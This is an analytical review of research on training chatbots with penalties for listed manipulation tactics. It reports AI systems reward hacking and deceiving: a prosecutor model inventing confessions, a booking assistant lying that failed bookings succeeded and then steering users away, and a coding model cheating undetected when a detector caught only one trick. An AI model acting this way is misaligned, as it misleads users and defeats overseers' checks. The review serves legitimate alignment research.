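Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. If a school pays teachers for their students' test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort between several tasks. When only the first of two tasks is measurable and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for it is

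$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction is how much effort the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If more effort on one task means less on the other, the best bonus is lower than it would be if only the measured task mattered, and it can even be negative. If the unmeasured task is essential and the agent can move effort freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

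The model assumes that pay is a linear function of measured performance, that effort has a cost, and that the agent will do some work without a bonus. A language model has no cost of effort, but its possible messages compete in a similar way because their probabilities must add up to 1, so sending one more often means sending others less. The economic result suggests that a strong reward for renewals will make a chatbot less likely to do things nobody measures, such as mentioning the cheaper plan. This is mainly an argument against the outcome reward, and it would apply even without a penalty.

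The economic theory doesn't always predict substitution. A less familiar part of the same article deals with bans, which an employer might use on personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. In this part of the model, an employee spends time on each personal activity until another minute of it is worth less to her than the commission she would earn by working. If phone calls are banned, she therefore spends the freed time on her job and none of it on other personal business. A tactic penalty would work the same way if the chatbot already used selective facts as much as was profitable and could always earn a steady extra reward through more honest persuasion. The chatbot in the worked example can't earn that steady reward, because the three messages compete for a single slot. The result on bans may fit better in a long conversation, where a chatbot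 can combine several approaches.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective that leaves out some of the attributes a person cares about. The person's utility increases with each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point improving one attribute means reducing another. A robot optimizes a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Another theorem gives two conditions under which utility must eventually fall below any chosen level: pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

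For the subscription chatbot, the mentioned attributes could be renewals and the absence of listed tactics, while an unmentioned one is how fully the customer understands her options. The omission matches the model, but other assumptions fit less well:

- **Increasing proxy:** once the detector finds nothing, the chatbot can't gain anything more from avoiding listed tactics, so the proxy doesn't keep increasing.
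- **Complete optimization:** training with a positive β stops short of the maximum.
- **Limited resources:** a chatbot that explains things badly could become more persuasive and more informative at the same time, at least until it reaches some limit.
- **Unbounded loss:** a customer who buys the wrong plan mostly loses the money she spent on it.

The theorems are therefore a reason to expect heavy training to worsen customers' understanding, but not to expect the unlimited harm in the formal result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that utility can rise if the robot keeps the attributes omitted from the proxy fixed, or if people regularly update the proxy. Holding a model close to its starting behavior is a crude version of keeping attributes fixed, because it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

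Could a better list solve the problem completely? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies (ways of behaving) such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. If $J_1$ is a policy's average proxy reward and $J_2$ its average true reward, this means that some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

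$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open region, where training can adjust every probability slightly in any direction. Unless one of the rewards treats all policies in the set alike, a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, and a proxy based on an incomplete list can't do that.

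The theorem assumes a finite environment in which reward depends on the current state and action. Conversations of limited length fit this if the state includes everything written so far. In the three-message example, training can adjust the probabilities freely. But a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can't adjust its behavior in each one independently. Its policies may therefore not include an open region. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant, but they don't show that a list of tactics would be such a proxy.

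In their example of a cleaning robot and three equally important rooms, it is safe to reward the robot for cleaning only two of them. Rewarding it for only one isn't safe, because the robot could clean that room and neglect the other two, which together matter more. An omission is harmless in this example when everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing included. By analogy, a list of tactics could leave out a few minor tricks, but hardly the concealment of important facts.

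Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below its starting level.

To apply this definition to the worked example, suppose the true reward is 1 for a balanced argument and 0 for anything else. Across the starting model's messages, the correlation between the training reward and the true reward is about −0.99 without the penalty and about +0.37 with it. With β at 1, the penalized training raises the share of balanced arguments slightly, from 70% to 72%, but it lowers the share to 48% with β at 0.2 and to 11% with β at 0.1. A penalty can therefore make the reward a reasonable guide for light training but still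 leave it a bad one for heavy training.

### Whether the penalty generalizes

The formula behind the worked example treats the probability of each message as a separate number, which means assuming that a penalty on fear appeals won't discourage other tactics. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its messages, so training that makes guilt trips and false deadlines less likely may also change how likely the model is to mislead by omission. Language models are trained on a lot of text about manipulation, and a model might learn from the listed examples that manipulation in general is unwanted.

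People often generalize this way. Most salespeople told not to invent deadlines would realize that their employer also didn't want them to hide the cheaper plan. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which never cover everything. Human agents fill the gaps by considering the consequences their community attaches to wrongful acts, and the paper argues that AI systems will need technical ways to do the same.

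Partial generalization could prevent substitution. In the worked example with β at 0.1, if the penalty of 1 on fear appeals also lowered the reward for selective facts by about 0.38, the share of selective facts would stay at its unpenalized 15%. With β at 0.2, a reduction of about 0.30 would be enough.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection. He argued that a word such as "poisonous" seems simple but covers an enormously complicated set of molecules, and that the set of outcomes people consider bad is also enormously complicated. A set of labeled examples would therefore be unlikely to cover every way of going wrong. This reply is weaker today, because current language models can use the word "manipulative" about as well as most people. But a model that has a concept doesn't necessarily act on it. When Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden and then rewarded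 only belief change, its written reasoning showed that it knew the prohibitions, but its speeches still used those strategies.

There is good evidence that the effects of narrow training spread to other settings. Training the larger Old Bailey prosecutor for belief change alone also more than doubled the number of claims it invented when selling a house or giving nutrition advice. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in their number game carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in the training. But in both cases bad behavior spread, and it doesn't follow that the effects of a penalty would too.

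Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, examined what a penalty does when undetected cheating is still rewarded during training. They used a version of the same number game with a detector that recognized only one way of cheating, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. Without a penalty, the model cheated this way on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped completely, but it removed the rule that each number may be used only once on about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who relied on the detector could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

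In a much simpler experiment, Ward and colleagues gave a small model extra reward for including "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in its answers about colors. The detector flagged every word except "indeed", and the penalized model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Adding "indeed" and adding "actually" are very similar tactics, yet penalizing "actually" didn't stop the model from using "indeed". However, a model this small may have had no useful concept of a needless intensifier, and the detector's blind spot was unusually easy to learn.

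Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found something similar in counseling replies. They trained a chatbot using a reward model's score minus penalties for a growing list of bad habits. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as it did without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered it. In another test, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs of replies chosen to correct the habits already found, and the chatbot then developed mostly different ones. But these habits, such as beginning with "Okay" and asking several questions at once, have little in common. A guilt trip and a hidden drawback both interfere with someone's decision. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model could generalize from examples of manipulation.

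Ward and colleagues also tried confining what the model learned from flagged answers to a removable part of the network, which they deleted after training. In the number game, they did this without any penalty, and the finished model hardly cheated, even in ways the detector missed. The method also suppressed undetected forms of cheating in six simpler environments, including the one with the intensifiers, but there they combined it with a penalty on flagged answers that the model gave with the removable part switched off. So detecting some forms of cheating can help suppress others, at least when training doesn't rely on a penalty alone.

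The evidence suggests that narrow training can generalize, but that the wider effect of a penalty may be too weak to overcome a direct reward for the unlisted behavior. A penalty could also discourage all manipulation early in training, only for the outcome reward to bring back the unlisted kinds as soon as the model tried them again. These coding and style experiments don't show whether the same would happen with manipulation, which a language model may understand much better as a single category.

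The penalty could also generalize in the wrong direction if the model learns from wording instead of from what makes a tactic manipulative. An accurate wildfire warning has more words in common with a fear appeal than a misleading statistic does, so training could suppress the warning but not the statistic.

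## Training experiments that penalized manipulative behavior

Only a few experiments have trained a model to influence or please someone while discouraging manipulation. The Old Bailey experiment comes closest to testing a penalty on tactics alone. The penalty clearly reduced the listed tactics, but it is much less clear whether unlisted manipulation took their place. An earlier experiment with simulated chatbot users had no list of tactics, but the model replaced one kind of deception with another.

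### The Old Bailey prosecutor without a penalty

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 and kept 100 for testing. Each trial came with a fixed set of evidence that only the prosecutor could see. The main prosecutors were Qwen3 models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger Qwen model played the juror.

With only the outcome reward, both prosecutors became very persuasive within 100 training steps. Against the skeptical juror, the smaller prosecutor's average gain rose from 0.49 and the larger one's from 0.37, both to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. The number of different listed tactics per trial rose by more than 25%, and invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

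In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor invented a confession in one defendant's handwriting, and then video from a surveillance camera in the pub. The juror had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed would be true, though perhaps incomplete. Inventing evidence therefore worked better than it would with a human juror, who might have doubted that a pub had a surveillance camera before 1913.

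The prosecutors did not always recognize that the claims they invented were false. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from several stages of training and asked the prosecutors whether they were true. Claims from later stages were easier to recognize as false, but the prosecutors got worse at recognizing false claims as training went on. They also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked the question on its own. This could make false information harder to train away than threats, because a model can avoid making threats without checking any facts.

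### What the penalty changed

For the penalized runs, the researchers put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prosecutor's prompt, marked as permitted or forbidden, and trained for 200 steps with λ at 0.3. The average number of listed tactics per trial fell by 56.7% for the smaller prosecutor and 55.3% for the larger. The shift in the juror's belief still grew, by 27.3% and 26.0%.

Without the penalty, and with a plainer prompt, the shift had grown by about 76% and 132%, so the penalty seems to have prevented much of the prosecutors' gain. This is some evidence against complete substitution, because if the prosecutors had switched to unlisted manipulation that worked as well as inventing confessions, they should have kept most of the gain. It doesn't rule out a switch to less effective manipulation.

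Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, such as dictating what the juror should conclude or misstating the burden of proof. Distortive tactics (false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumors) were harder to remove. One likely reason is that the penalty ignores repetition, so it stays the same unless the prosecutor removes every invented claim. The training algorithm compares each attempt at a trial with other attempts at the same trial. If all of them contain at least one invented claim, they all lose the same 0.3, and this part of the penalty doesn't steer training.

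Some invented claims may also have gained more than they lost to the penalty. A forged confession that moves the juror from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.3. This is my calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a larger λ, or a penalty for every invented claim, might have reduced distortion further.

In a separate run without the penalty, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors to tell invented claims from real evidence. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this but still used about as many listed tactics as before.

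Training the prosecutors on good examples first helped more. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini argue some of the cases, kept 614 conversations in which the judge found no listed tactic, and had the prosecutors imitate these before the penalized training. Listed tactics then fell by 72.1% for the smaller prosecutor and 60.5% for the larger, while the belief shift grew by 31.0% and 48.5%. The small prosecutors' trade-off between persuasion and listed tactics was then roughly the same as that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Having the prosecutors imitate their own conversations without listed tactics made little difference by the end.

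This fits the point that training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. A prosecutor that has seen strong honest arguments can switch to them when making things up no longer earns reward. But the examples weren't enough without the penalty, because the outcome reward soon brought back many of the listed tactics.

The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, and with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror. It also appeared in selling a house and giving nutrition advice, where the penalty again reduced coercion more than distortion.

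### Where the persuasion went

Wei and colleagues don't report how often the penalized prosecutors used the 31 permitted strategies or how many claims they invented per trial. The first omission matters more for substitution, because the published results don't show whether penalized prosecutors used permitted strategies more than unpenalized ones did. Those strategies include priming (small cues that often work unconsciously), playing to the listener's existing beliefs, and time pressure.

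The paper includes a transcript of a penalized prosecutor in the case of the sailor's bag. The prosecutor no longer uses the forged confession or the video and argues from the real evidence, which is a large improvement. After two rounds, the juror is 82% sure of guilt and votes to convict. But the evidence also included testimony from one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag to her own bed and didn't know how it reached the back room, where a constable found the clothes. The prosecutor never mentions her in those two rounds, and it tells the juror that the locked room has no innocent explanation.

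The unpenalized prosecutor also left her out of its first two rounds, and the prompt had told both prosecutors to choose which evidence to reveal. The transcript therefore shows a kind of slanting that the penalty did not remove, rather than substitution caused by the penalty.

Another weakness is that the same Qwen model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the listed tactics afterwards. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to phrase a listed tactic so that the model missed it. The number game in the previous section showed that detectors' scores can fall while the behavior persists. The human check offers some reassurance because its 30 conversations included some from penalized prosecutors, but those came from step 100, halfway through training.

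### The booking assistant that changed the subject

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In each round of training, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down". The chatbot acted as a therapist, advised users who were considering something risky, answered political questions, or helped users make bookings.

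In the booking task, the chatbot's booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to rate the chatbot badly when it told them. After training, the chatbot lied to users that the booking had gone through, cast doubt on whether they should book at all, or asked for more details as if the tool had not failed.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations before training. They tried four filters:

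- The first asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful.
- The second asked the same thing with a long set of ethical guidelines.
- The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2.
- The fourth used the first filter's question, but kept the rejected conversations as negative examples.

Filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user wanted to fly from San Francisco to Bali but was nervous about the monkeys at the temples. In its reasoning, the original model wrote that it would apologize for the failed flight search. After training on ratings, the model wrote that it would not mention the failure. After training with a filter, it wrote that it would discuss the monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations with fewer of them.

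This is the clearest case of substitution so far, because the researchers could compare models trained with and without the filter. Some steering had already appeared without the filter, but once lying was no longer rewarded, steering replaced it. Steering may also be harder to notice, because a user steered away from Bali may never learn that the search failed, while a user with no ticket will eventually discover the lie.

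### What carries over to a list of tactics

These filters all asked about harm in general and didn't use a list of persuasion tactics, so the result can't show that a list failed because it was too short. The judge in the booking task was also told that users couldn't see the tool's errors, and was given hiding them as an example of deception. Steering a user away without mentioning the error plainly fits that description, but the judge still let much of it through.

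The result is therefore at least as much of a problem for general principles as for lists. When Williams and colleagues later measured the chatbot's behavior, they asked the same GPT-4o-mini separate questions about particular behaviors, including nudging users not to book. Given a description of what to look for, it detected the nudging well enough for them to track its increase. A filter that named this tactic might have blocked it, though the chatbot could then have switched to endlessly asking for more details.

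The incentive does carry over. A behavior keeps its reward whether it escaped because nobody listed it or because the judge failed to recognize it. Three of the filters only discarded conversations, which is milder than a penalty, but the fourth used them as negative examples, much as a tactic penalty would. The reported shift towards steering occurred with that filter too.

The task also gave the chatbot few good options. The tool never worked, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the honest message had a very low outcome reward. The conversations also ended before a user could arrive at the airport and find they had no ticket. Substitution might have been weaker if users had given the chatbot some credit for telling them to try again later.

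### Where filtering helped, and where the tests misled

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best on every task. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the harmful conversations from the training data, but the therapy model still learned from the remaining conversations to encourage harmful habits.

The researchers' blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the model extrapolated from mild indulgence to extreme encouragement because, among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly more indulgent replies got better ratings. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The model kept doing what the filter rejected, so this isn't substitution. But filtering the training examples may not be enough if more indulgent replies still get better ratings.

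Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The AI therapist remained about as harmful, but its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the safety training had worked.

Average behavior can be misleading in the same way. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Its benchmark scores were no different from the original model's. If a tactic penalty shifted manipulation to a small group of vulnerable users, a test on typical customers could easily miss it.

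All these users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the tasks were unrealistic. Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot.

### Penalizing false beliefs

A developer could also ignore tactics and penalize their effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a seller who wanted a buyer to come to a house showing. They measured how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth:

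$$D = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_{\text{after}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_{\text{before}} \rVert_1\right)$$

$\phi$ records whether the house has each of five features, such as a garage, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation are $b_{\text{before}}$ and $b_{\text{after}}$, and $n$ is the number of messages from the seller. The double bars mean adding up the errors over all the features.

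Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of one. If the seller's only message raises her belief to 95%, $D$ is 0.45. If the seller doesn't mention a garage and her belief doesn't change, $D$ is 0. If the seller admits that there is no garage and her belief falls to 5%, $D$ is −0.45. A seller trained to lower $D$ therefore has a reason to volunteer the drawback. This is an advantage over penalizing a list of tactics, which doesn't handle omissions well, but it depends on having a record of the relevant facts.

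The measure also matched human judgment fairly well. Across 60 conversations, it correlated with people's ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

The best training run reduced the deception score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to 0.11, which is 77.6% below the standard Llama 3 8B chat model's 0.49. The seller's task reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the chat model. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant loss, but it is about a quarter of the reward. Reduced deception may not be the cause, however, since a run trained only to maximize task reward, with a different algorithm, also ended at 0.40. Another model, trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations, had a reward of 0.52 and a deception score of 0.25.

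The large reduction is limited evidence about substitution because the best run aimed only to reduce deception. It therefore lacked the strong reward for influence that is supposed to push a model towards other kinds of manipulation. A run that rewarded both honesty and success reached 0.29, with a task reward of 0.41.

Even with a strong outcome reward, this penalty would miss manipulation that creates no false beliefs. For example, a seller could describe all five features of the house accurately and then make the buyer feel guilty for wasting his time. The Old Bailey list could be used to detect guilt trips, but it permits them. Abdulhai and colleagues' training results cover the buyer's beliefs and the seller's reward, not this kind of pressure. A seller who can prolong the conversation could also reduce his penalty by doing so, because dividing by $n$ makes the same false belief count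 for less after more messages.

### When the list grows during training

The counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues shows what can happen when developers keep adding to a list of penalties, although it doesn't concern manipulation. At step 25, the system began to penalize replies that padded a simple exercise with unrequested scientific explanations. It added more penalties for unrequested explanations at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, even though a separate check was supposed to reject any new entry that an old one already covered.

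This looks a lot like Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, with the chatbot moving to a slightly different kind of lecture each time. But some later entries may instead have caught old habits that earlier ones had missed, because the system added at most one penalty every five steps and its descriptions were quite narrow.

Whichever is right, the replies improved overall. At the end of training, penalized chatbots showed fewer than two of the listed habits per reply on average, compared with more than four for chatbots trained without penalties. The penalized chatbot also did better on a separate test of counseling quality, averaging 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 6 late in training, compared with 3.39 without penalties. Two other judging models also preferred it. The higher counseling score suggests that new bad habits did not fully replace the old ones.

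### Which explanations remain

The Old Bailey experiment has no comparable measure of manipulation outside its list. Jose and colleagues' propaganda experiment has a similar gap, since it counted only listed techniques after training. The four experiments discussed here leave different explanations open:

| Study | What training discouraged | What the researchers measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
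| Wei and colleagues | 11 listed tactics | Listed tactics and the juror's belief | Whether permitted or unlisted manipulation rose, or the judge missed reworded tactics |
| Williams and colleagues | Conversations that a judge called harmful | Particular harmful behaviors and user ratings | Whether a better judge, or a better-rated honest reply, would have prevented the switch |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | False beliefs about a house | The buyer's beliefs and the seller's reward | Whether pressure rose while beliefs became more accurate |
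| Baldo and colleagues | A growing list of bad habits | Listed habits and counseling quality | Whether similar later entries were new habits or old ones |

Further analysis could resolve much of the uncertainty about the Old Bailey prosecutors without any new training. Wei and colleagues have a judge for all 42 strategies, so they could compare how often penalized and unpenalized prosecutors used the permitted ones, given the same prompt and number of training steps. A different judging model could repeat the count to check for tactics the first one missed. Because every trial has a complete list of evidence, a judge could also look for what the prosecutor left out, starting with the testimony about the sailor's bag.

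## Persuasion that lists of emotional tactics miss

A penalized chatbot can switch to unlisted manipulation only if unlisted methods also work. Studies with human participants suggest that a lot of influence remains when listed tactics are rare, at least over political opinions. The Old Bailey and booking assistant experiments don't measure influence over people, because the prosecutors had to persuade another language model and the assistant dealt with simulated users.

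### Fewer listed cues, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for experiments on public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after either talking to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or reading a set of cards. The chatbot always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one chatbot condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The cards were also one-sided, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

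In the policy conversations, the judging model found at least one of the eight listed cues in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The results for participants were much closer:

| Public policy outcome | Told to use cues | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion moved at least halfway to the end of the scale it already leaned towards | 56% | 55% | 47% |
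| Opinion switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a matching petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

None of the differences between the two chatbot conditions was statistically significant. Both conditions beat the cards on everything except donations.

The cues may still have had an effect. The published counts are compatible with a switching rate anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 10 points higher when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate. The experiment also compared more cues with fewer, because the goal-only conversations contained some too. If the cues were spread evenly over five responses, about 37% of the goal-only conversations would have contained at least one, compared with 84% of those with instructions to manipulate.

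The goal of persuading someone seems to bring out some listed cues on its own. In separate conversations with simulated participants, cues appeared in 1.9% of responses when the chatbot's task was to help someone decide, and in 22.3% when it had a side to argue for. A tactic penalty would therefore have cues to remove even if nobody had asked the chatbot to manipulate.

### Finance, health and the individual cues

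The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in three of the twelve comparisons, all outside public policy. In the investing task, 49% of participants who already leaned towards the promoted fund moved much further towards it, compared with 42% in the goal-only condition. In the health task, 55% switched to the promoted supplement, versus 41% in the goal-only condition, and 59% strengthened an existing preference, versus 50%. On that last measure, the goal-only chatbot did worse than the cards (58%).

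Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their judge only there, so their results don't establish that listed cues work better in finance and health. The chatbot might have used more guilt and fear in the health task, or it might have made more false claims once it had no instruction against deception. Participants also found the health chatbot less engaging and more repetitive than the others, which the researchers think may be due to its built-in safeguards on health topics.

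People changed their beliefs and behavior less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, but changed their beliefs more in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for multiple tests, and a chatbot may resort to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. If the tactics did cause these differences, a chatbot would lose little persuasive power by giving up fear and guilt. Training would be more likely to produce substitutes for maligning and induced doubt, because those tactics would have been increasing the chatbot's reward.

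### Facts as a means of persuasion

The largest study of the question suggests that when a chatbot rarely uses such cues, it persuades people with facts, or at least with statements that sound like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. One instructed the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the listener's moral values, and another to use "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

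The most effective prompt, with instructions to present a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. None of the eight prompts called for guilt trips or false deadlines, so the study can't show that facts work better than those. But it does show that a chatbot can strongly persuade people without any of the tactics on Google DeepMind's list.

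Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call its *information density*. Across the prompts, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.76, although the uncertainty was large (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions. A designer could hardly put "makes many factual claims" on a list of forbidden tactics, because a good answer to a medical or legal question also makes many factual claims.

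But the additional claims were less reliable. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The share of accurate claims was 62% under the information prompt, down from 78% under the others. A typical conversation therefore contained more than nine inaccurate claims, up from about two.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one claim per conversation, but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Like reinforcement learning for persuasiveness, this procedure favors whatever persuades, but it doesn't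 change the chatbot's parameters. By contrast, fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

### Out-arguing the experts

If the number of claims matters this much, a chatbot should have an advantage over people because it writes faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

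The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still lost by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at about human length and speed. This reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7.

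Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages changed more than the number of claims, so these results don't isolate the effect of information density. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and it also predicted which human persuaders were more persuasive.

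A tactic penalty that removed every guilt trip would leave this advantage intact, and the advantage may be growing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt from the 2025 study with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the experiment didn't compare models directly. Limiting reply length would be a crude remedy. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, a concise chatbot wrote about half as many words but still made two-thirds as many claims.

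Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a chatbot that someone talks to every day could repeat the persuasion.

### Persuasion in everyday conversations

In these experiments the chatbot had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied what chatbots do without such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. For comparison, they told the model to be persuasive in some of the conversations. They then used a judging model to check for 40 persuasion techniques.

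Chatbots that were not told to persuade still used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 messages. This is less alarming than it sounds because the catalog of techniques includes logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of the messages, and almost any answer that gives a reason would count as one. Framing, which appeared in 34.3%, matters more here because a chatbot can frame a choice misleadingly without saying anything false or emotional.

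Reddit users answering the same questions used negative emotion more than the chatbots did. They also sometimes used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the chatbots' messages. Lists of emotional tactics seem to describe how people pressure each other better than how chatbots usually influence people. Mental health was an exception, with the chatbots offering encouragement in 53.1% of messages, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement is often what the person needs, but it can also reinforce a harmful belief.

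When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, framing became 18.4 points more common, and invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. A detector that looks for forbidden tactics would miss this drop, because the problem is something the chatbot has mostly stopped doing.

The audit used simulated users, and finding a technique in a message doesn't show that it would change anyone's mind, so the results are better evidence about which techniques chatbots tend to use than about how those techniques affect people.

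### When the goal is an action

The subscription chatbot is rewarded when a user renews, not when she changes her opinion, and facts may matter less for renewals. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The information prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it was the weakest of eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

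The other strategies included stirring up emotion, making people anticipate regret, and starting with a small commitment before asking for a larger one. A strategy's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on signatures, although with only eight strategies a moderate correlation would have been easy to miss.

All eight strategies came within 7.5 points of each other. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, selective facts earned almost as much reward as fear appeals. A chatbot that had to stop using emotional appeals could get nearly as many signatures by other means. Some of these means would be harmless, such as helping people plan when and how they will sign. Escalating small commitments is more questionable, and it isn't one of Google DeepMind's eight cues.

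### Better arguments or worse facts

A designer might be pleased if a tactic penalty led a chatbot to replace emotional pressure with facts. The listener can question a factual claim, look it up or learn from it. Facts can also correct false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes follow-up work in which chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories had no effect when they had to persuade without counterevidence. If a penalty led a chatbot to use more evidence and less guilt, the penalty would arguably have succeeded, even if the chatbot remained just as persuasive.

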